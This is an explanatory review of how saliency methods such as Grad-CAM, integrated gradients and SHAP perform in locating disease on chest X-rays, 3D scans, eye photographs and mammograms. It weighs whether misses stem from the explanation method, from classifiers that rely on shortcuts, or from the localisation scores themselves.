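# Do saliency maps find the disease in medical images? Whether the explanation method or the classifier is to blame when they miss

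## What does a saliency map show, and why is a miss ambiguous?

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each part of an image by its supposed influence on a classifier's prediction. In medical imaging, the classifier is usually a neural network that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a probability for each of several diseases. Software lays the map over the image in colour. The procedure that produces the map is called a saliency method, and well-known ones include Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SHAP and occlusion.

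Researchers often judge saliency maps by whether they fall on the disease that a radiologist would outline, and many maps do not. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines. With the better of its two networks, the highest point of the map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the outline for 88.8%. When a map misses, the saliency method may misrepresent what the classifier used, the classifier may rely on something other than the disease, or agreement with an outline may be a poor test. The remedy would be a better map, a better classifier or a better test, respectively.

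### Learning from labels without locations

Most of these classifiers learn from image-level labels, which record whether a disease is present but not where, largely because marking locations is expensive. For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) collected 108,948 frontal chest X-rays from 32,717 patients and took the labels from the radiologists' reports. Their software searched the reports for eight disease terms and used grammatical rules to discard negated mentions such as "clear of pneumothorax". Crowd workers without medical training could not have done the labelling, and Wang and colleagues thought that drawing boxes around every abnormality might be "completely nonviable". A radiologist drew boxes on fewer than a thousand of the images, mainly for testing. The collection later grew to 112,120 images and fourteen findings, under the name ChestX-ray14.

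Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a 121-layer network on that larger collection to detect pneumonia. Write $y=1$ for an image whose label includes pneumonia, $y=0$ for any other, and $p$ for the network's predicted probability. Leaving out two factors that balance rare and common labels, training minimises the loss

$$L = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

For an X-ray labelled with pneumonia, the loss is 1.61 if the network predicts 0.2 and 0.11 if it predicts 0.9. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss. The loss formula has no term for position in the image, so the network can lower its loss by responding to hazy lung tissue or, just as well, to anything else that tends to accompany the label, such as a hospital's marker on the film. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease is called a shortcut.

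AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, can't be used to determine whether the explanation method or the classifier is to blame for a miss either. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Rajpurkar and colleagues report 0.768 for pneumonia and 0.889 for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). These values depend only on how the network ranks the images, so they would be the same whatever part of each image produced the ranking.

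*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) points out that a reader who sees a probability but no location cannot check the model against the image. Saliency methods are appealing because they extract a location from a network trained on labels alone, without further annotation.

### How the main methods work

The simplest map uses the input gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) scored each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. The class score is the network's raw output for a disease, before it is converted into a probability. A large derivative means a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

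But an input can contribute to the output even when changing it slightly has no effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so it attributes nothing to $x$, although $x$ produced the entire output. A classifier's output can be flat in the same way when it already assigns a diagnosis a probability close to 1.

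Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, commonly all black, and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the toy function, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. But the individual scores still depend on the baseline. A pixel that is black in the X-ray scores exactly zero against a black baseline, however the network uses it. This is a problem for pneumothorax, where the abnormality is a dark band of air.

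Occlusion needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether a network identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context, and the same question now arises in radiology. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left the ball in the picture visible, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". However, a patched image resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone.

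SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores each feature by how much it adds to the model's output, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose an X-ray has two regions, A and B, and the expected output is 0.1 with neither known, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it scores 0.5. B likewise scores 0.3. The two scores sum to 0.8, the difference between the base value of 0.1 and the output of 0.9. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP values for images are estimates. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 random X-rays to stand in for missing content and drew 100 samples per map.

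### Class activation mapping, with numbers

Class activation mapping, or CAM, reads the map from inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly some learned visual pattern is present at each position. In many networks the next step averages each feature map over all positions, and the class score is a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant, the bias. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w^c_k$ is its weight for disease $c$, then Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, define the map as

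$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w^c_k f_k(x,y).$$

The weighted sum of the averages equals the average of the weighted sums. On a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, with class score $S_c$ and bias $b_c$, it follows that

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y)=S_c-b_c .$$

Grad-CAM extends the idea to convolutional networks that lack the averaging step. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the fixed weight with the average gradient of the class score over the feature map, and then set negative values to zero (the ReLU operation), because they want only the evidence in favour of the class:

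$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)},\qquad L_c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k f_k\Big).$$

The Grad-CAM paper also applied the method to networks that answer written questions about a picture. These were forerunners of today's vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. In a network that has the averaging step, every gradient equals $w^c_k/HW$, so Grad-CAM is the positive part of CAM divided by $HW$, the number of cells.

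Here is an invented case with a 2 by 2 grid, two feature maps with weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5.

| Quarter of the image | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The class score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, or a probability of about 0.73. The score minus the bias is 1.5, which equals the average of the CAM column. Grad-CAM keeps the peak in the lower right but drops the −2 in the upper left, so a reader would not learn that one quarter of the image counted against the disease.

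Chapagai and colleagues conclude that in such networks the map is a spatial rearrangement of the class score, not an independent measurement of the decision. CAM can still mislead, because the map accounts exactly for the score only at the last layer. Each cell there depends on a wide area of the image, and the pixels that raised its value need not lie directly beneath it. The grid is also coarse. For a 224 by 224 pixel input, the size CheXNet uses, this kind of network ends in 7 by 7 cells, and software stretches those 49 values over the whole X-ray.

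### Localisation, faithfulness and reliance

Localisation, faithfulness and reliance are often confused. Localisation is how well a map agrees with the region an expert marked as diseased. Faithfulness is how well a map agrees with what changes the classifier's output. Reliance is how much that output depends on a given feature or region, and it is a property of the classifier, regardless of what any map shows.

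Two measures of localisation come up repeatedly. The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is the share of maps whose highest point falls inside the expert's region. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area shared by two regions divided by the total area they cover together. If the expert marks 4 squares, the map marks 8, and 3 of them coincide, the IoU is 3 divided by 9, or 0.33. The same map may well count as a hit, because its highest point only has to fall in one of the 3 shared squares.

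Faithfulness is harder to measure because it needs a reference for what the classifier responds to. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion, which masks parts of an image and records how far the classifier's score drops. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM scores and these drops was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. CAM reached 0.208. Grad-CAM did better than the other methods tested, but its agreement with occlusion was weak, and occlusion is also a saliency method with its own faults.

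One chest X-ray can show how one of these properties can hold without another. Rajpurkar and colleagues show the map for a patient who has a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) on the right side and a chest tube to drain it. In the caption, they say the model detects the abnormal lung. Suppose, for illustration, that hiding the tube cuts the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.3, while hiding the trapped air leaves it at 0.9. The classifier would then be relying on the tube, which is there because a doctor has already found the disease.

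- A map that peaks on the tube, outside the marked air, is faithful and has poor localisation.
- A map that peaks on the air has good localisation and is unfaithful.
- A map with one warm cell over both is a hit, and is about as faithful as its resolution allows, yet gives no hint that the tube matters.

The printed heat map fits a classifier that relies on the lung. It fits one that relies on the tube too.

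Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to tell three types of tumour apart on brain scans. It classified 94.9% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the Grad-CAM peak fell on the tumour in only 7.1% of them. Two of the three faithfulness measures still gave their best scores for pituitary tumours. Blanking out the areas that the map scored highest made the probability collapse. The third measure, which starts from an uninformative image and restores the highest-scoring areas first, gave its worst score for them. The same pattern would arise if the probability for pituitary tumours collapsed under almost any disturbance, so the good scores are not firm evidence that the map was right. Akter and colleagues add that earlier researchers had predicted the type of tumour in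 this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour, but they do not claim that their own network did the same.

### The good and bad model, the good and bad method

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it is hard to separate errors of the model from errors of the attribution method, and that every empirical test they could think of ran into this problem. A later thought experiment from chest X-ray research sharpens the point.

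Suppose two classifiers both have a perfect AUROC, so accuracy can't be used to tell them apart, but one relies on the diseased region and the other on a confounder elsewhere in the image. Suppose also that there are two saliency methods, and only one reflects what a classifier uses. A researcher who doesn't know which is which picks one classifier and one method, compares the resulting maps with a radiologist's outlines and finds poor localisation. The researcher can't tell from this result whether the fault lies with the classifier, the method or both.

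| Classifier | Saliency method | What the map usually does | How it could still land on the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Marks the disease | This is the intended result |
| Bad | Good | Marks the confounder | The confounder lies next to the disease |
| Good | Bad | Misses | By accident |
| Bad | Bad | Misses | By accident |

Three of the four pairs of model and method produce a miss. People invented saliency maps for the pair with a bad model and a good method, where the map exposes a classifier that works for the wrong reason. A good model with a bad method is the most damaging pair, since the researcher may discard a sound classifier because of a bad map. When both are bad, replacing only one doesn't fix the problem. The poor score is the same in all three cases, so the researcher can conclude only that the model, the method or both are bad.

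How much one can infer about the classifier from a miss therefore depends on how far one already trusts the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five classifiers rely on the disease, that half of all saliency methods are faithful, and that a classifier-method pair misses whenever either part is faulty. Then 60% of pairs miss, and the classifier is faulty in only a third of those. If 95% of methods were faithful, 24% of pairs would miss, and the classifier would be faulty in 83% of them.

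Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case in which a saliency map was useful. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. This suggested that the network had learned a gender stereotype, and evidence from outside the map confirmed it. The network was labelling several female doctors as nurses, and 93% of the nurses in the training images were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues balanced the training set, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%.

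The thought experiment concerns poor maps, but good-looking maps are ambiguous too, because a bad method can land on the disease by accident. The heart sits in much the same place in every frontal chest X-ray, and Qiu found that a box in a fixed position passed a lenient overlap test for an enlarged heart every time. A map that favoured the middle of the chest for reasons unrelated to the classifier would look excellent on that disease. In the invented population above, half of the methods are faithful. If faulty pairs (those with a bad model, a bad method or both) land on the disease three times in ten, then 58% of all pairs produce a hit, and nearly a third of those hits come from faulty pairs.

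Sundararajan and colleagues tried to get around the problem by working out what mathematical properties any sound method must have, then building a method that has them. These requirements rule out some bad methods, such as the plain gradient, which gives an input no credit where the function is flat, but they don't single out one correct map. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, give each input half. Both sets of scores add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". A chest X-ray classifier is a far less transparent function than this one, and there is no oracle to check its maps against.

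The argument also assumes that a classifier that works for the right reasons will rely on the area inside the outline, and that the overlap score measures agreement fairly. Neither assumption is certain. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a butterfly for which integrated gradients also marked the leaf beneath it, and such context can be legitimate evidence.

### Four positions

Researchers disagree about which explanation carries the most weight.

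Some researchers think saliency methods misrepresent how the classifier works. They look for maps that fail a weight-randomisation test, meaning the maps don't change when random values replace the classifier's learned weights.

Another possible explanation is that the classifiers use shortcuts. A map that misses the disease may then accurately show what a badly trained network relies on.

Qiu focuses on misleading measurement, using position nulls as evidence. These controls keep the size of a predicted box but move it elsewhere, to show how much of a localisation score can be achieved without any knowledge of the image.

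The thought experiment leads to the last position, that maps and outlines alone cannot show whether the explanation method or the classifier is to blame for a miss. Researchers need another way to find out what the classifier relies on. For instance, they can add an artificial mark, called a planted cue, to images so that they control whether the classifier relies on it.

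## How often do saliency maps miss the disease?

Saliency maps often miss the disease, and the rate varies with the type of disease, the classifier and the kind of image. In studies of mammograms, the highest point of a Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion in 41% to 58% of cases. In a study of three-dimensional scans, a radiologist judged that none of 150 Grad-CAM maps pointed to the core of the lesion. In most of these studies, researchers could not tell whether the explanation method or the classifier had failed, because nobody knew what the classifiers relied on.

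### Seven methods against radiologists

The most detailed comparison with radiologists comes from chest X-rays. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 images, and tested the maps on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images to provide the reference. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. All five knew which findings each image contained, so they only had to locate them. Saporta and colleagues scored the three radiologists against the reference in the same way as the maps, so the human score measures how well radiologists agree with each other, and it is below 1.

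Some of the ten findings are compact, such as a lung lesion, and others are spread out, such as consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. One finding, "support devices", covers pacemakers, tubes and catheters, so it isn't a disease.

Saporta and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three network architectures. They ran the other four methods (Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion) only on DenseNet121. To calculate IoU, they turned each map into a region with an automatic threshold. They scored an image only if both the reference and the classifier's output contained the finding, so that a missed diagnosis did not count as a poor map.

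Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 did best overall but still worse than the radiologists. In the preprint, its IoU averaged 24.0% below theirs and its hit rate 29.4% below. These percentages are relative, so if radiologists hit 90% of the time, a 29.4% shortfall would put the map at about 64%. Grad-CAM was significantly worse than the radiologists on five of the ten findings by IoU and on seven by hit rate. Chapagai and colleagues found a hit-rate gap of similar size.

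The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 65.9% below. But Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly higher than the radiologists' on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation, and more than double theirs on consolidation. This is possible because the radiologists' IoU drops when they draw the borders of a hazy area differently from one another. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

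Support devices are the most puzzling case, because the classifier detected them with an AUROC of 0.969, among the highest of the ten, but Grad-CAM's hit rate was only 0.355 and its IoU 0.163. The radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9. The classifier's accuracy on such conspicuous objects is a reason to suspect Grad-CAM, and so is the method's coarse resolution. Its 14 by 14 grid covers an X-ray that is often 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell spans about 143 pixels, far more than the width of a catheter. But the classifier may also rely on things that accompany the devices, such as heart monitor wires and stickers on the skin, which a patient with a breathing tube is likely to have too. Saporta and colleagues told the radiologists to ignore these, so a map that correctly showed the classifier relying on them would count as a miss.

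The maps matched small and irregular findings least well. Saporta and colleagues rescaled each property of the outlines to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line to the IoU scores. The fitted IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest outline to the largest, fell by 0.43 from the most compact shape to the most elongated, and fell by 0.26 from the most rectangular to the least. The number of separate patches had no clear effect. A coarse map would produce this pattern even if the classifier relied on exactly the right tissue. But small lesions may also be harder for the classifier to learn, which would make it more likely to rely on something else.

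Maps also overlapped better with the reference when the classifier was more confident. The rank correlation between predicted probability and IoU was 0.285 over all findings and 0.690 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Part of this link may come from how IoU was calculated. Saporta and colleagues treated the map as empty if the probability fell below a chosen cut-off, which gives an IoU of zero on any image that contains the finding. The hit rate involves no such cut-off, and it rose with confidence for only four of the ten findings.

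None of these results can show whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault. Saporta and colleagues proposed the thought experiment about good and bad models and methods to explain why their benchmark could not settle the question.

### Eight methods against an average outline

Radiologists are a demanding standard, so it helps to compare the maps with something much simpler. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays, using 10,675 images for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. The methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients, smoothed versions of both, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works backward through the network), a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and XRAI,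 which scores whole regions of the image.

They set a lower standard by averaging all the experts' outlines or boxes from the training and validation images into a single map, identical for every patient. For a higher standard, they trained a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia on the experts' markings to locate the disease directly.

Arun and colleagues measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's region, and recall is the share of that region that the map highlights. Both depend on the cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted, and the AUPRC summarises them over all possible cut-offs. A perfect map scores 1, and a map of random values scores roughly the share of the image's pixels that are diseased, which is small for most pneumothoraces.

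| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method to beat the average marking. Of the other seven, Grad-CAM and the two methods based on guided backpropagation were statistically level with the average marking for pneumothorax, and the remaining four were worse. For pneumonia, all seven were worse. The networks trained on locations beat every saliency method on both diseases, so the X-rays contain enough information to locate the disease better than the maps did. That doesn't show what the classifiers relied on, since they learned from labels alone.

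Arun and colleagues also ran a weight-randomisation test, in which they scrambled the network layer by layer and compared the new maps with the originals using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. A method passed if its maps from the fully randomised network resembled the originals less than maps of two different patients typically resemble each other. Five of the eight methods failed on the pneumothorax data and two on the pneumonia data. XRAI, the best at locating the disease, failed on both. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and the combination of the two passed on both.

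On the pneumonia data, the smoothed gradient and smoothed integrated gradients methods located the disease better when the network had random weights than when it had trained ones.

In their remaining tests, Arun and colleagues checked whether the maps stay the same when researchers train the network again. To measure repeatability, they trained the same architecture twice and compared the two sets of maps. To measure reproducibility, they compared maps from two different architectures.

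| Structural similarity | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, worst and best method | 0.176 to 0.643 | 0.270 to 0.836 |
| Reproducibility, worst and best method | 0.169 to 0.487 | 0.184 to 0.754 |
| Two networks trained to locate the disease | 0.976 | 0.802 |

XRAI had the highest value in every comparison, and on the pneumonia data it was more repeatable than the RetinaNet. A low value is harder to interpret, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features, and faithful maps should then differ.

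No method passed all of Arun and colleagues' tests. Unlike a comparison with outlines, the tests could expose a method that responds too little to the classifier's weights, but they included no equivalent test for the classifier. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may use a chest tube, much of which can lie outside the outlined pneumothorax, or signs that the patient was already in hospital, such as an X-ray from a portable machine.

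### MRI and CT scans

Three-dimensional scans are harder because a map has to find the right slice and then the right place within it. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared two classifiers on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. One was a 3D ResNet, a conventional convolutional network, with Grad-CAM maps. The other was a transformer, a network whose attention weights set how much each slice and each patch of a slice contributes, and these weights served as its map. A radiologist graded 50 maps per model from each dataset without knowing which model had produced them.

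| Maps out of 50 | Right slice, Grad-CAM | Right slice, attention | Lesion core, Grad-CAM | Lesion core, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 40 | 0 | 26 |
| Chest CT | 14 | 49 | 0 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 47 | 0 | 3 |

In total, Grad-CAM highlighted the right slice in 37 of 150 cases and never highlighted the core of the lesion. The attention maps found the right slice in 136 cases and the core in 57. The ResNet may be partly responsible for the failures on the knee scans, because its AUROC of only 0.69 shows it had learned relatively little about torn menisci. On the breast scans its AUROC was 0.91, but none of the 50 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the core of the tumour.

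Müller-Franzes and colleagues changed the classifier and the saliency method at the same time, so either change could explain the improvement. The transformer was also the more accurate classifier, with an AUROC of 0.94 on the breast scans and 0.85 on the knees. The grades are one radiologist's yes-or-no judgements, with no outlines to check them against.

A published example doesn't show how often saliency maps find the disease, and it can make them look much better than a count would. In the malignant breast MRI that illustrates *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), every method that explains a specific class highlighted the lesion, though Grad-CAM did so more diffusely. The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.73 over three classes.

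For some diseases, such as schizophrenia, nobody can draw an outline. The brain changes are subtle and widespread, and researchers still disagree about where they are. In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026) therefore set the very lenient standard that at least half of the map should fall on the brain. They trained seven architectures on MRI scans of 101 patients and 91 healthy people. Four of the seven failed to meet the standard, even though Jelitzki and colleagues drew the brain's boundary generously to allow for Grad-CAM's blur and used only scans that the networks had classified correctly.

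All seven networks had an average accuracy above 70%, with no significant difference between them, so the failures didn't show in the classification results. The failures are especially odd because software had already removed the skull from the images, leaving only blank space outside the brain. Jelitzki and colleagues suspect that the networks had memorised features of a small dataset. The networks could also have picked up the brain's outline or traces of the skull removal. But Grad-CAM itself may be at fault, because a network's feature maps need not be zero where the image is blank, and Grad-CAM can then assign a high score to empty space.

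Even the two networks with the most plausible maps disagreed. Jelitzki and colleagues looked for the places where each network's maps differed most between patients and healthy people, and the top 1% of these places did not overlap between the two networks. The networks agreed only loosely, in that both sets of maps highlighted mainly frontal regions, which fits earlier research on schizophrenia. Since the scans and the saliency method were the same throughout, the differences must come from the networks or from the way Grad-CAM works on each architecture, but the study had no test to separate these causes.

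### Photographs of the eye

Glaucoma falls between these cases because doctors know roughly where to look but cannot outline the disease precisely. Glaucoma thins the rim of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and usually starts in the upper and lower parts of the side nearest the temple. For *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023), Sigut, Fumero and colleagues trained 20 networks, five from each of four architectures, and applied nine saliency methods. They dropped guided backpropagation and Score-CAM because, on some architectures, the maps from these methods changed too little when the networks learned from partly false labels.

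They divided the disc into six sectors, treated everything around it as background, and recorded which of the seven areas contained most of a map's strongest pixels. For their own photographs that the networks classified as glaucoma, the temporal sector (the middle of the side nearest the temple) came first in 23% of maps. The lower temporal sector and the background each came first in 17%. The upper temporal sector, where doctors would expect early damage, came first in only 10%. On photographs from another collection, G1020, the background came first in 28%.

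The classifiers were clearly at fault on G1020. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes, was as high as 0.97 on Sigut and colleagues' own photographs but never above 0.53 on G1020, and guessing would give 0.5. No saliency method could have shown such classifiers relying on signs of glaucoma. But poor accuracy can't explain every miss. On a third collection, REFUGE, the best network reached 0.89, and the background still ranked first more often than any sector in the photographs classified as glaucoma.

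Sigut and colleagues consider several explanations. The nerve fibre layer around the disc may contain signs of glaucoma, so a map that marks the background could be right. The networks may respond to the texture of the whole photograph, which no small region would capture. Gradient methods may also undervalue a region when the network's output is already close to its maximum.

They also compared maps while holding either the network or the method fixed. When different methods were applied to the same network, the plain gradient and its smoothed version agreed closely, with a median rank correlation of 0.94. The plain gradient and integrated gradients reached only 0.40, and Grad-CAM and occlusion agreed little with each other or with the other methods. These differences must come from the methods, because the network was the same. When the same method was applied to different networks of one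 architecture, the typical correlation was also low, below 0.25 for two of the four architectures. Both the method and the network therefore affect the map considerably.

### Mammograms

Hit rates on mammograms are also modest. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, none of which tested whether explanations helped radiologists in practice. In the one benchmark devoted to saliency maps, by Cerekci and colleagues, the hit rate was 0.41 for Grad-CAM, 0.30 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.35 for Eigen-CAM. No hit rate rose by more than 0.01 when they counted only the cancers that the classifier correctly identified, so wrong diagnoses explain almost none of the misses. But a classifier can use a shortcut to reach a correct diagnosis. Mellado and colleagues reached hit rates of 0.56 and 0.64 with maps designed for the task.

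Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, went further towards separating the explanation method's errors from the classifier's. Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do. Jaheen trained classifiers with three architectures to distinguish malignant from benign lesions and tested the maps on 1,345 images of malignant lesions. A map scored a hit if its peak lay within 5 millimetres of the lesion. Grad-CAM hit 58% of lesions in non-dense breasts but only 44% in dense ones. A random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance doesn't account for the gap.

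Much of the gap between dense and non-dense breasts comes from the kinds of lesion they contain. Calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that the maps locate poorly, appeared in 59% of the malignant images of dense breasts, compared with 32% for non-dense breasts. Adjusting for lesion type, size and similar factors shrank the gap for Grad-CAM from 14.1 hits per 100 cancers to 7.6, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

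For the main analysis Jaheen used a score that takes the size of the lesion into account. If the lesion covers a share $\pi$ of the breast and receives a share $E$ of the map's total saliency, then, leaving out a small correction that keeps the value finite,

$$\lambda=\log_2\frac{E/\pi}{(1-E)/(1-\pi)} .$$

A lesion that covers 2% of the breast and receives 8% of the saliency scores about 2.1, because it has roughly four times as much saliency per pixel as the rest of the breast. A uniform map scores 0. Grad-CAM scored 0.86 lower in dense breasts before adjustment and 0.15 lower afterwards. For occlusion, the gap fell from 1.27 to 0.56 and remained significant, but one architecture accounted for most of it. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, no gap was significant.

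Three controls test the image, the saliency method and the classifier in turn. To test the image, Jaheen made a map that marks small bright spots without using a classifier. It scored 0.44 lower in dense breasts, so lesions there stand out less in the image itself. All three saliency methods had larger unadjusted gaps than this, but only the excess for occlusion remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

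As a test, Jaheen replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, and the gap disappeared for Grad-CAM. It also disappeared for integrated gradients, which Jaheen checked on one architecture. The gap therefore depends on what the networks learned and is not built into either method.

The third control measures reliance on the lesion without using a saliency map. Jaheen filled in the lesion with an imitation of the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the malignancy score fell, then subtracted the average fall from filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The difference was smaller in dense breasts, both before and after adjusting for lesion type. The classifiers relied less on the lesion there, so the maps were worse partly because they accurately reflected worse classifiers. This helps explain the gap between dense and non-dense breasts, but not why Grad-CAM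 also missed 42% of the lesions in non-dense breasts.

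## How much of the miss comes from the way it is measured?

A localisation score depends on where the bright part of a map falls, how large that part is, how researchers turn it into a box and who drew the reference outline. A map can therefore score well or badly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the saliency method or the classifier. On chest X-rays, Qiu found that some of these choices change a score by more than most of the improvements reported for new methods.

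### Boxes in the wrong place

Many diseases tend to appear in the same part of the chest, so a box placed without using the image can still overlap the disease. Photographs have the same problem because the main object is often in the middle. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) therefore includes a baseline that involves no learning and places a blurred bright spot at the centre of every photograph. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compared methods for locating objects under a single set of rules, and the five most recent made no major improvement on CAM. Earlier researchers had used marked locations to choose their settings, although their methods were supposed to learn from labels alone.

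Qiu applied this kind of control to chest X-rays, using the 984 boxes released with ChestX-ray14, which cover eight findings on 880 images. Qiu's software drew a box around the bright area of each map, then made three copies of the same size, one shifted, one placed at random and one at the centre of the image. For each finding, the map's box has to beat the best of these copies, which are called position nulls. Since the boxes are the same size, any advantage must come from position.

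The same test on CheXlocalize, the set of radiologists' outlines used in the seven-method comparison, covered 2,744 boxes on 584 images. A box passed if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the expert's box. The pass rates below are averages over the findings.

| Images and method | Map's own box | Best moved box | Findings on which the map won |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, CAM | 0.490 | 0.392 | 2 of 7 |
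| ChestX-ray14, Grad-CAM | 0.547 | 0.406 | 3 of 7 |
| CheXlocalize, CAM | 0.653 | 0.606 | 2 of 8 |
| CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM | 0.598 | 0.606 | 2 of 8 |

On ChestX-ray14, moved boxes got 80% of CAM's score. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's boxes did slightly worse than the moved ones. When Qiu required an IoU of at least 0.1 instead, CAM did better on two of seven findings in ChestX-ray14 and Grad-CAM on four. Results were similar with two other network architectures.

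Qiu left the eighth finding in ChestX-ray14, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), out of the count because a fixed box passed every time. Without cardiomegaly, CAM's average falls from 0.490 to 0.417.

For nodules the reverse is true. Grad-CAM's map contained real information about where they were, even though its boxes passed on only 13% of them. In each of three training runs, the map's box found 7 to 10 nodules that the moved box missed, while the moved box found none that the map's box missed.

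The win counts are probably too low. Qiu counted a win only if it was statistically significant in all three training runs after correction for multiple tests, and each finding had only 79 to 180 boxes, so a modest advantage could easily go undetected.

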